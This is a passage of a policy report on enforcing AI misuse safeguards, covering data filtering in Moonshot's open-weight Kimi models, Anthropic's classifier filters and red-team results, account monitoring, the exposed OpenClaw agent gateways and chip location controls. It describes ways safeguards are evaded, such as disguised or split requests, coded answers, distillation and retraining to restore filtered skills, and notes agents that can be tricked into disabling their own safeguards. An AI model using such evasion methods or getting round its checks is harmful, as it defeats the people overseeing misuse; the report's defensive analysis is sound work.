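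Moonshot then compared the result with a version trained without the removal. The test gave a model the source code of a real program, a short hint and three attempts to take control of the program through a recently disclosed flaw.

| Model | Share of exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
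| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The figures for the predecessor and the rival come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The filter removed 9.5 of the 57 points that further training would have added to the score, or about a sixth. The number of tasks the model failed doubled, but an attacker can retry after a failed attempt.

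One likely reason for the small effect is that programming skill also helps with hacking, and Moonshot wanted to keep that skill. Another is that the filtering came late. According to the company's Kimi blog, K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, so it started with whatever K3 had already learned, whereas the models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained from scratch. A developer could fix the second problem by filtering earlier, but Moonshot's figures can't separate the two explanations.

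Moonshot has not published the test, so nobody outside the company can repeat it. It also did not say whether retraining would restore the missing skill, which for an open-weight model is at least as important as the score on release day. Public measurements are possible. NIST, the US standards institute, reports that US government testers had scored K3 at 32% on a different exploit test, ExploitBench. TechInformed reports that American and British testers also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. If refusals fail even before anyone tampers with them, it is reasonable to try removing some of the skill.

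Moonshot defends the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with other models. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company aims not to publish weights that push hacking ability beyond what already exists. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been available for at least three months. DeepSeek's open-weight model also did better on Moonshot's own test, so the release probably added little to what attackers could already get. The comparison with closed models is less reassuring, because their providers can watch for attacks and close accounts, and the same ability is easier to misuse once anyone can download it. Moonshot's standard also allows it to release more capable weights whenever a competitor releases a stronger model.

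### What legitimate users lose

Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations find flaws in their own software, particularly older systems that nobody else examines. A model that is worse at exploiting flaws may also be worse at showing a security team which flaws are urgent.

A filtered model may also make up answers about subjects removed from its training data. When asked common health questions, Rathi and Radford's filtered models often produced nonsense and sometimes fluent falsehoods, such as a claim that dry lips can be a symptom of heart disease. A deployer who doesn't know what the developer removed could pass such answers on to customers. Refusal training can help, because a refusal to discuss medicine does less damage than a made-up answer.

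Refusal training worked better with token filtering than with document filtering. Models trained on text with placeholders for medical tokens learned to refuse medical questions about twice as often as unfiltered models, without refusing many ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model learns the difference between subjects it was trained on and subjects it wasn't. But it struggled to distinguish between branches of medicine that had been filtered out, so a developer couldn't easily let it discuss neurology but not infectious disease.

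Developers can give some users the knowledge back. A company that hosts its own model could let approved researchers connect it to a database of the missing material, which would use the same weakness that lets attackers supply information. It could also keep a full version for trusted customers and release only the filtered one. Maiwald and colleagues describe a newer way to produce both versions from one training run. The developer trains the model to concentrate a hazardous skill in one part of the weights, then deletes that part from the public copy.

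If a vaccine laboratory needs knowledge that was filtered out of an open-weight model's training data, it can retrain the model on the laboratory's own papers. This is inconvenient but affordable. Filtering is a limited defence for the same reason, because people who want to misuse the model can also retrain it.

### How the methods score on NIOSH's five properties

The five properties of a good engineering control, from CDC's guidance, separate the methods fairly clearly.

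| Property | Refusal training | Unlearning | Data filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the original design | No, added after pretraining | No, added after pretraining | Yes |
| Stops the hazard at its source | No, the knowledge remains | Partly, by disrupting the knowledge | Yes for specialised knowledge, but not for information users supply |
| Prevents users from modifying it | No | No | Partly, if suitable data is hard to find |
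| Needs minimal action from the user | Yes, until the deployer retrains the model | Yes, until the deployer retrains the model | Yes |
| Doesn't get in the way of the job | Mostly, apart from needless refusals | Mostly, but can damage related knowledge | Mostly, except for specialists in the missing subject |

All three methods do well on the fourth property, which written rules and optional filters fail, because a deployer who downloads the model and does nothing else still gets the protection. Data filtering keeps this advantage even when the deployer fine-tunes the model for an unrelated purpose. After such fine-tuning, the other two methods depend on the deployer to test the safeguards again, and few small deployers will.

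Data filtering is rated "partly" on the third property mainly because of subjects such as bioweapons, where good teaching material is scarce. For viral proteins, the rating would be "no".

### Release cannot be undone

Developers can't recall downloaded weights. Even if they release a corrected version, the people who most want to exploit a flaw have the most reason to keep the old one. The UK's AI Security Institute warns, in a statement quoted by The Decoder, that the growing hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

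A safeguard in released weights has to withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks show only the minimum an attacker could achieve, and that others may find better ones. Retraining will probably also become cheaper. Even a filter that nobody tampers with may protect less over time, because the model can use whatever hazardous information later becomes public, and better search tools will find more of it.

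This makes it important to test tamper resistance before release, while the developer can still withhold the weights. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. During those twelve days, outsiders could test the model's hacking skills, but without the weights they couldn't measure how much hacking ability retraining would restore. Only the developer and any testers it trusts with the weights can run that test before a release.

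## What can a company enforce when it hosts the model itself?

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own computers can repair a safeguard after release. It can also read each request, block it, or close the account that sent it, and it can change any of these controls overnight.

### One request, step by step

Suppose two people run a gardening app, and a user asks it how to mix a pesticide. The app adds its own instructions, such as telling the model to use simple language, and sends everything to a hosted model through an API. Providers differ in the details and the order, but the request typically goes through steps like these:

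| Step | What the provider checks | Who does it | Can the deployer switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and identity | Whose account is this, and what may it use? | Software, with staff for sensitive access | No |
| Input filter | Does the request seek something dangerous? | A classifier | No, unless the provider grants an exemption |
| Model | Should the model refuse? | The model, through its training | No, but clever wording or fine-tuning can weaken refusals |
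| Output filter | Is the answer becoming dangerous? | A classifier | No, unless the provider grants an exemption |
| Usage limits | How much has this account sent? | Software | No, but it can ask for a higher limit |
| Log review | Do requests form a suspicious pattern, within one account or across several? | Software, then staff | Usually not, though a contract may limit what the provider stores |
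| Suspension | Has the customer broken the rules? | Staff or software | No, though some providers allow appeals |

A *classifier* here is a model that sorts text into categories, such as harmless and dangerous.

The two gardeners may never have read the provider's usage policy, but their requests go through the same computers and filters as everyone else's. The provider maintains one set of filters even if it has a million customers.

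The provider can also fix a flaw for everyone at once. In mid-2026, the US government imposed export controls after somebody found a *jailbreak* (a way past a model's safeguards) for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

Quick repairs greatly reduce the risk from a common-mode failure. In the earlier example with 175,000 deployers, a built-in control cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 83% to 16%, and a universal break that lasted all year raised it back to 83%. If the provider repairs the break after 30 days, the yearly chance is about 26%, and if it takes a week, about 19%. These figures assume that attackers strike at random times, but an attacker who has been waiting for a break may need only a day.

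### How Anthropic's classifiers work

Anthropic has published more about its filters than most companies. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes the first version, which used two classifiers. One checked the user's input, and the other checked the output as the model wrote it, so it could stop an answer halfway. The researchers trained them on large pools of harmless text and on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of harmful and permitted kinds of content. When a new threat appears, they can change the list and generate new examples.

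That system required 23% more computing and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which made it hard to use widely. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor. The researchers found that attackers could exploit the separation between the old system's two classifiers. An attacker could scatter a harmful request across pieces of text that each looked innocent, or get the model to answer in coded language that made sense only beside the question. The researchers therefore replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question.

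An attacker who uses this kind of disguise to get past a filter may get worse advice. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 got 74.2% right when asked plainly, but only 49% and 32.3% under two different disguises. The difference between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

The exchange classifier took 50% more computation to run than the old pair, so the researchers split the work into two stages. The first stage is a *probe*, a simple calculation on the activations that the main model already produces as it writes. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion. If the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, a larger classifier also examines it, and a weighted average of their scores determines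 whether it is blocked.

A false alarm from the probe only triggers a second check, so the probe can be set to flag many more exchanges than a filter that refuses outright. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, it sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. OpenAI also uses two stages, starting with a fast check of whether an exchange concerns biology.

### What Anthropic's own tests found

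Anthropic recruited people to red-team each version by trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as high-risk if it worked on more than five questions and produced at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Running cost, relative to the first | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
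|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages without a probe | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages starting with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last system faced an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. The one high-risk attack took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a way to get all eight answers in that much detail. In a separate test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, roughly 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best probe alone. Recorded attacks can't adapt to a new defence, so the real success rate is probably higher.

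The clearest result is the reduction in overhead. If the first system in the table added the 23% reported in 2025, the last adds less than 1%, which removes a good reason for not having a filter. The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the rate for their own version of the older design was only 0.073%.

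The evidence on robustness is also weaker than it may seem from 1,736 hours of testing. At the first system's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to produce about 3.7 high-risk attacks, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. Outside the paid programme, expert attackers found universal jailbreaks against the two-stage system that had no probe, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

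Refusals are rare partly because these filters cover a narrow subject. Few customers ask about nerve agents, but many write code that resembles hacking. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 with safeguards that also covered cybersecurity, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that they were triggered in under 5% of sessions, including some harmless ones. A session can contain many exchanges, so this figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05%, but customers would notice these interruptions much more.

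The same problem affected Fable 5.1, released in September. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post on Anthropic's published results, notes that the safeguards lowered the model's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, by 5.1 points on tasks unrelated to security. Anthropic acknowledges in its *System Card* (2026), a report on testing the model, that the filters will continue to block some harmless work. The company chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking than its predecessors. It also reports fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

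### What outside testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading companies' safeguards by trying to bypass them. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), its testers had found a universal jailbreak, one that works for many different forbidden requests, in every system they had examined.

The effort needed to break a system had risen sharply, though. AISI compared two systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in ten minutes with a publicly known method, but needed more than seven hours and a new method to break the second. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. Seven hours of expert work would discourage most casual offenders but is a small obstacle for a well-funded group.

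Expert hours may also become a less useful measure of how hard a system is to jailbreak. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Inventing such a technique takes expertise, but later attacks that use it depend more on computing power.

Protection also varies a great deal between companies and subjects, and some companies have made little use of the opportunity hosting gives them to protect their models. AISI found that some recent systems fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, and that models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak. How well a model resisted attack depended on how much effort the company had put into its defences, and had almost no relationship to the model's general ability. Much of that effort went into biology. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International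 AI Safety Report 2026*, explain that this was because several developers added safeguards to their 2025 models after tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Outside evaluators usually need the company's permission to test a model before its release. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes the first time AISI was left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic has since given other outside evaluators access similar to its employees', but it still chooses the evaluators.

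### Making attackers start again

A filter that an expert can break in 30 hours may still be good if the provider doesn't allow 30 hours of attempts. Anthropic's testers made about 114 attempts an hour, which comes to roughly 3,400 in 30 hours. A customer who made that many would leave a long record of suspicious exchanges. If the provider closed an account after 50 failed attacks, the attacker would need nearly 70 accounts, and identity checks would make each one harder to open. An attacker could get by with fewer accounts by practising on a different model first and making only the last few attempts on the real target.

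People can't review all the alarms. A service that handled 100 million exchanges a day and flagged 0.05% of them would produce 50,000 alarms. At two minutes each, checking them would take more than 200 full-time staff. Software therefore has to group the alarms by account, payment method or style of attack, and pass only the worst cases to a person. OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks in under two years, which shows that reviews of this kind catch some organised offenders.

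Enforcement is harder with small deployers because the provider's customer is often not the person typing. An attacker could work through the gardening app's chat box, and the provider would see only the gardeners' account. Closing that account would cut off hundreds of innocent users and might ruin the business. The provider can ask deployers to attach an anonymous code for each user to their requests, so that it can block one person without cutting off the whole app. But this works only if the deployer does it properly, so the provider is again relying on deployers, which hosting was supposed to avoid.

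### Giving vetted customers more

Filters can't separate a criminal from a security team when both ask for the same code. Providers can partly solve this by finding out who is asking. Anthropic, for example, offers one underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that want Mythos for security work or biomedical research must apply through a verification programme. Anthropic first released the earlier version, Mythos 5, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

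Everybody else can still get some help from a weaker model. When a request to Fable 5 touched a blocked subject, the service passed it to Claude Opus 4.8 instead of refusing. This is better for a customer who has triggered a false alarm, but the weaker model then needs good safeguards too. According to paddo, every attack that succeeded in Anthropic's tests of the 5.1 version ran on the fallback model. That limited the attackers to the weaker model's abilities, although those may be enough for some purposes.

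Anthropic also used Mythos 5.1 to power Claude Security, a product for all its enterprise customers. These customers can benefit from the model's skill without direct access to it, an arrangement close to substitution in the hierarchy of controls.

Vetting can exclude legitimate customers, such as a two-person security firm that does useful work but lacks the reputation or the time to get through an application. A vetted account is also worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, so the provider has to monitor its most trusted customers too.

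Fine-tuning needs separate checks because even retraining on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, as Hossain and colleagues found with open-weight models. The host can screen the examples a customer uploads, test the altered model before deploying it, and keep its filters outside the model, where fine-tuning can't change them. Probes may need recalibrating, since fine-tuning can shift the activations they read. AISI warns that access to fine-tuning may create weaknesses that are hard to mitigate.

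### Anthropic's release pause

If its filters aren't good enough, a host can withhold the model from the public. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive disclosed that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, according to a passage quoted by Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic had found that the classifiers did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require. It had also limited its staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

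This pause is separate from Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that neither decision affects models already on sale. The newest of these, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out three weeks before the essay. Since the pause covers general release, vetted customers could presumably still receive new models.

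In the hierarchy's terms, Anthropic found an engineering control inadequate and moved up to elimination, at least for a while. The pause is good evidence that a company will sometimes accept lost sales because its filters are too weak. But Anthropic both sets the standard and decides when the classifiers have met it, and its competitors can keep releasing models.

Amodei answers that good practices spread. He writes that when new recruits tell rival companies they chose Anthropic for a particular practice, the rivals become more interested in it. That may work for practices that require little sacrifice, but a pause requires a lot. He also proposes legislation to regulate the pace of frontier development.

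### How misuse escapes the host

Criminals can steal a deployer's API key, or open accounts in other people's names and sell access to them. The company has then verified someone other than the person using the account. Usage limits reduce the damage. A gardening app that suddenly sends thousands of questions about network security should attract attention, but a thief who sends only a few requests a day is much harder to notice.

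Attackers can also divide a task between providers. The exchange classifier evaluates a question and its answer together, but no company's classifier has access to what a customer has asked another company. An attacker may be able to send one harmless-looking request to each of three providers and combine the answers into something that any one of them would have blocked. Providers could warn each other about suspicious accounts, though this would mean sharing customer information with competitors. These warnings wouldn't help if the attacker did the most incriminating part on a self-hosted model.

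*Distillation* takes the model's abilities out of the host's control. A developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model acquires some of the same skills but none of the host's filters or account checks. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can use those skills without an account.

OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies of distilling their models. Developers also distil their own models, usually to make smaller and cheaper versions. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use in their terms when the aim is to build a competing model.

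Filters for dangerous content do little against distillation, because most of the questions used for it are about ordinary subjects such as programming or mathematics. The host has to rely on identity checks, usage limits and patterns in its logs. These measures are more likely to slow distillation than to stop it, because a patient company distilling the model can spread its questions over thousands of accounts.

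### What hosted control costs

To find patterns across accounts, a provider has to store and search what people write. Someone who asks a small health app about an embarrassing illness may not know that the model's provider can read the question. The provider could keep only flagged exchanges and delete the rest quickly. That would protect most users' privacy, but it would make an attack spread over several months harder to spot.

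Customers also become dependent on a few companies and the governments that regulate them. The export controls interrupted Fable 5 within weeks of its launch. A small business that had built its product on the model could have done everything right and still had the product stop working.

Customers who dislike these conditions can move to open-weight models, and they now sacrifice less performance by doing so. In July 2026, AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. A deployer that leaves over an annoying filter also loses all the provider's other controls. False alarms are therefore a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because the provider can no longer protect honest customers from mistakes once they leave.

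The short gap also limits what hosted safeguards can achieve against determined attackers. AISI argues that these safeguards are valuable because they create an "adaptation buffer", a period when defenders know about a dangerous capability but most criminals can't yet use it cheaply. A software company could fix the worst flaws in its software in several months, but preparing for an engineered pathogen in that time is much harder.

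### How hosted controls score on NIOSH's five properties

| Property | Input and output filters | Account monitoring and suspension | Tiered access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the original design | No, added around the model | No, added to the service | Partly, if the provider plans the tiers before release |
| Stops the hazard at its source | Partly, since the model keeps the knowledge but the filter blocks the answer | No, it usually acts after an attempt | Partly, by keeping the riskiest functions from unvetted customers |
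| Prevents users from modifying it | Yes, though some can evade it | Yes, though some can open new accounts | Yes, though some can steal or borrow access |
| Needs minimal action from the user | Yes | Yes, unless the provider relies on deployers to identify their users | Yes, except for applicants |
| Doesn't get in the way of the job | Mostly for weapons, less so for programming and security | Mostly, apart from mistaken suspensions | No, for honest specialists who don't get approval |

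Hosted controls do much better on the third property than safeguards inside open weights, but that property concerns only users. Unless a law or contract requires a filter, the provider can remove it, as DJI removed its no-fly zones.

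## What can be enforced when deployers run the model themselves?

A deployer that downloads a model can leave out every filter the developer recommends without the developer knowing. But the deployer still needs software to load the model and connect it to tools, and chips, which it either buys or rents from a cloud company. That leaves three places to apply controls: the software, chip sales, and cloud rentals.

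| Control point | What it can observe | What it can block | Who can remove the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment software | Requests and actions, but only on the deployer's machine | Connections from strangers, access to files, actions nobody has approved | The deployer, often by changing one setting |
| Cloud provider | Who pays, how many chips they rent and for how long | The customer's access to the machines | The provider |
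| Chips | Roughly where a chip is, and perhaps what software it has loaded | Nothing or all computing, depending on the design | The manufacturer, or someone skilled enough to break the chip's protection |

### What OpenClaw's defaults were

OpenClaw is a free program for running an AI agent on one's own computer. It became popular in the last week of January 2026, according to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*. Its Austrian developer, Peter Steinberger, first called it Clawdbot, then renamed it Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw by the end of the week. Users connect the agent to their email, calendars and other services so that it can act for them. The model may run on a provider's servers, where hosted filters still apply, but the provider doesn't decide which files and accounts the agent can reach.

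The agent takes instructions through a "gateway", the part of the program that listens for connections. Anyone who gets into the gateway can use the agent as if they owned it. The research non-profit MITRE (2026) reports that on 25 January a security researcher found hundreds of exposed control pages and obtained the login details of connected services.

News reports and the project disagreed about who could reach the gateway by default. Techzine and Bitdefender reported that OpenClaw listened on every network connection, including the public internet. According to the project's documentation page *Network exposure*, the gateway on an ordinary computer accepts connections only from that computer by default. Inside a *container*, a sealed-off compartment in which a program has its own files and network address, the default is to listen on every connection.

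*SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis*, a community review of the research behind the news reports, concludes that the reports confused the two kinds of installation. For a program in a container, "this computer" means the container, so a local-only gateway would lock out its own user. OpenClaw's setup script for Docker, a popular container program, therefore opens the gateway to the surrounding network by default. A user who puts the agent in a container to protect the rest of the machine may end up with a more exposed gateway.

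For ordinary installations, the local-only default seems not to have changed since at least 31 January, when Censys described it. On 26 January, the project tightened the login rule so that a gateway open to other machines won't start unless the user has set a password or token. In May, OpenClaw extended the container defaults to machines rented from Fly, a cloud service.

### Why the exposure counts differ

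Several security companies, including Censys, Bitsight and SecurityScorecard, tried to count the exposed agents. Bitsight's results appear in Cruz's *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, and SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* refers readers to a dashboard that updates every 15 minutes. Two later counts used Censys's data. The security blog CyberDesserts (2026) published one in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*. An executive at the security company Cato Networks made the other during a VentureBeat interview, which Claw Times reposted.

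| Date in 2026 | Exposed instances | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys |
| 27 January to 8 February | More than 30,000 | Cruz |
| 9 February | 40,214 | SecurityScorecard |
| February peak | 135,000 | SecurityScorecard |
| Late March | About 500,000 | Cato Networks |
| 31 March | 63,070 | CyberDesserts |

Some of the early growth was real, since the program was spreading fast, but the companies also searched in different ways. Censys searched for web pages with either of the program's older names in the title, so it missed pages that already used the new one. SecurityScorecard found 24,034 instances by page title, and its fuller search also used the program's icon and security certificates. The 40,214 instances shared 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*.

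The two March figures are the hardest to reconcile because they differ eightfold, even though they come from the same company's data within days of each other. CyberDesserts' figure is safer to use because it published its query, which counted only instances that had answered a scan since 30 March. The larger figure may include old records or several entries for one machine. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that classifies AI agents, repeats the larger figure and attributes the exposure to badly configured containers, cloud hosting and users' own choices.

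An exposed instance isn't necessarily open to everyone. Censys found that most of the pages it could reach still required a token. CyberDesserts points out that an instance can still be unsafe after it drops out of the count of exposed instances, because closing the connection doesn't change what the agent is allowed to do.

### What a safe default can do

Ollama is also private by default, yet the scan of Ollama hosts found 175,108 that people had opened to the internet. A private default protects people who never change the setting, but not someone who opens the gateway because it is the quickest way to reach the agent from a phone. German machine operators often bypassed guards for a similar reason.

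OpenClaw handles this better than a private default alone would, because the login rule still applies after the user opens the gateway. The documentation also recommends private connections for remote access, which let deployers connect remotely without exposing the gateway.

However, the login rule helps only people who have installed a version that includes it. In SecurityScorecard's February data, 78% of exposed instances still had one of the two older names, Clawdbot or Moltbot. The community review treats all of these as predating the login change, but the name Moltbot dates from the day after it, so probably only the 39.5% called Clawdbot lacked the new rule.

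Keeping up with repairs also took a lot of work. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April, or more than six a day. Claw Times reports that OpenClaw has no central kill switch and no way to patch every copy at once, so each administrator has to install the updates.

The count fell by about half between the February peak and 31 March, and CyberDesserts attributes the drop partly to warnings and news coverage. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different companies' scans. If CyberDesserts is right, many deployers will correct a dangerous setting once they hear about it, even though nobody can punish them.

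### Permissions and isolation

An agent's permissions matter as much as its network settings. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), OpenClaw's main session runs outside any sandbox by default and usually has the same privileges as the user. If the user can delete the company's accounts, so can the agent. The agent can also change its own program files and settings, so someone who tricks it might get it to switch off a safeguard the deployer meant to keep.

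Instead of writing this kind of software themselves, most deployers build on a framework whose makers have already decided how to confine the agent. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Hu, 2026) examined 70 such projects as they stood in March 2026. AI agents helped search the code, and human researchers checked the evidence and made the final classifications.

About 17% of the projects ran the agent's actions directly on the host computer with no isolation. Another 45% used separate processes, which provide only partial protection. A further 31% used containers, and 7% used a stricter sandbox. Every project with container isolation also had a *policy engine*, software that checks an action against a set of rules before allowing it. Among the other projects, 23% had one.

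The exact size of that contrast is doubtful. Hu also reports that 89% of projects combined the two features, which is impossible if only 31% used containers. The coded data are not public, so outsiders can't find the error. The direction of the result is still plausible because a team that cares enough about security to isolate its agent will probably also restrict what the agent may do.

A small deployer who picks a well-protected framework gets several safeguards at once, though adding a container to a project wouldn't necessarily make it safer in other ways. There are far fewer framework makers than deployers, so a regulator or a large customer could reasonably start by asking the makers for safe defaults.

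Fewer projects kept records of security events than used isolation. Hu found that 40% of projects kept none, and only 5% kept the tamper-evident records an inspector would need. The deployer also writes the policy engine's rules, so a deployer who wants to commit fraud can write rules that allow it. Defaults and isolation mainly prevent accidents and break-ins.

### What a cloud provider can see

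Many people who run their own models and agents do so on rented machines. In the CyberDesserts count, three Chinese cloud companies hosted about half of the 63,070 exposed agents, with roughly 14,000 at Tencent, 12,000 at Alibaba and 5,400 at Baidu. These companies could have disconnected the agents they hosted or warned the operators.

A cloud provider knows who pays, how many chips the customer has rented and how much data goes in and out. It may be able to tell training from ordinary use, since chips that train a model together exchange data constantly. It usually can't tell what the model is writing. Providers promise customers not to look, and *confidential computing*, which encrypts data even while a chip is working on it, can prevent them from looking.

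Governments have therefore concentrated on the customer's identity and the size of the workload. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train very large models. A 2023 executive order had called for the reports and set a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

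A threshold of that size is designed to catch developers. If a data-centre chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 30,000 chips would need about three months to reach 10^26 operations, and a cloud provider could hardly overlook a job that large.

Removing a safeguard takes far less. In *Deep Ignorance*, reversing the data filter meant retraining a model with 6.9 billion parameters on about 300 million tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the total is

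6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 operations.

That is about eight million times below the threshold, and one such chip could finish the job in under nine hours. A threshold low enough to catch this job would also catch a very large number of students and small companies, and the provider could not tell which of them was doing something wrong.

Identity checks don't depend on the size of the job, so they are more useful against the many small deployers. They discourage casual offenders and give investigators somewhere to start after a crime. But offenders can use stolen identities, rent computing power through a reseller, move to a provider in a country that doesn't require the checks, or run a smaller model at home.

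Identity checks would become more important if Congress restricted remote access to chips, because cloud companies could comply only if they knew who their customers really were. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the proposed AI Overwatch Act also targets Chinese AI companies that use advanced chips in overseas data centres.

### Four kinds of chip control

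A chip can carry a control wherever it goes, including into a data centre that no inspector will ever visit. The simplest proposal is *location verification*, which could work as follows:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret key inside the chip.
2. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

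No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem more distant, but can't make it seem closer without extracting the key and using it on another machine.

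An *expiring licence* would add a way to stop the chip. The chip would work only while it held a valid licence, signed by the manufacturer or a government and good for, say, 1,000 hours of use. Before the licence ran out, the owner would apply for another, and the issuer could refuse if the chip had moved or changed owners. A smuggled chip would stop working once its licence ran out, without anyone having to find it.

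*Remote attestation* shows what software a machine is running. As the machine starts, it calculates a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software being loaded. A chip in the machine signs the fingerprint together with a random number supplied by the checker, so the owner can't reuse an old answer. The checker compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. In principle, this could show that a deployer is running a particular model with its filter attached.

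Attestation is available on Nvidia's data-centre chips from the H100 onwards. Customers mainly use it to check a rented machine before they trust it with private data. A deployer who has removed the filter can avoid detection by declining to send a report. Attestation would become a barrier if cloud companies, or the services an agent connects to, refused machines that didn't send one.

*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* would enforce rules in the hardware itself. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a separate "guarantee processor" on the same device as the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor would hold rules, such as a limit on training without safety tests, and could produce evidence that the chip had followed them or block work that broke them. The device would disable itself if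 somebody tried to break into the enclosure. Approved parties could update the rules as the technology changed.

These mechanisms are at very different stages:

| Mechanism | Status in December 2026 | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | Exists in data-centre chips | Nothing by itself |
| Location verification | Tracking software exists, but the industry calls mandatory tracking untested | Nothing by itself, though it can expose smuggling |
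| Expiring licences | Proposal for AI chips | All computing on an unlicensed chip |
| Flexible guarantees | Proposal, although some component designs exist | Computing that breaks the rules loaded on the device |

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Location verification is the control closest to becoming compulsory. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to reduce the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. As drafted, it would accept facility inspections, written assurances from companies or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Inspections and written assurances are administrative controls, so the law might not lead to an engineering control.

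In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

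The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reports that this was the last approval the chip bills needed to be included in the defence package, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. If the package became law, the Commerce Department would have to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.

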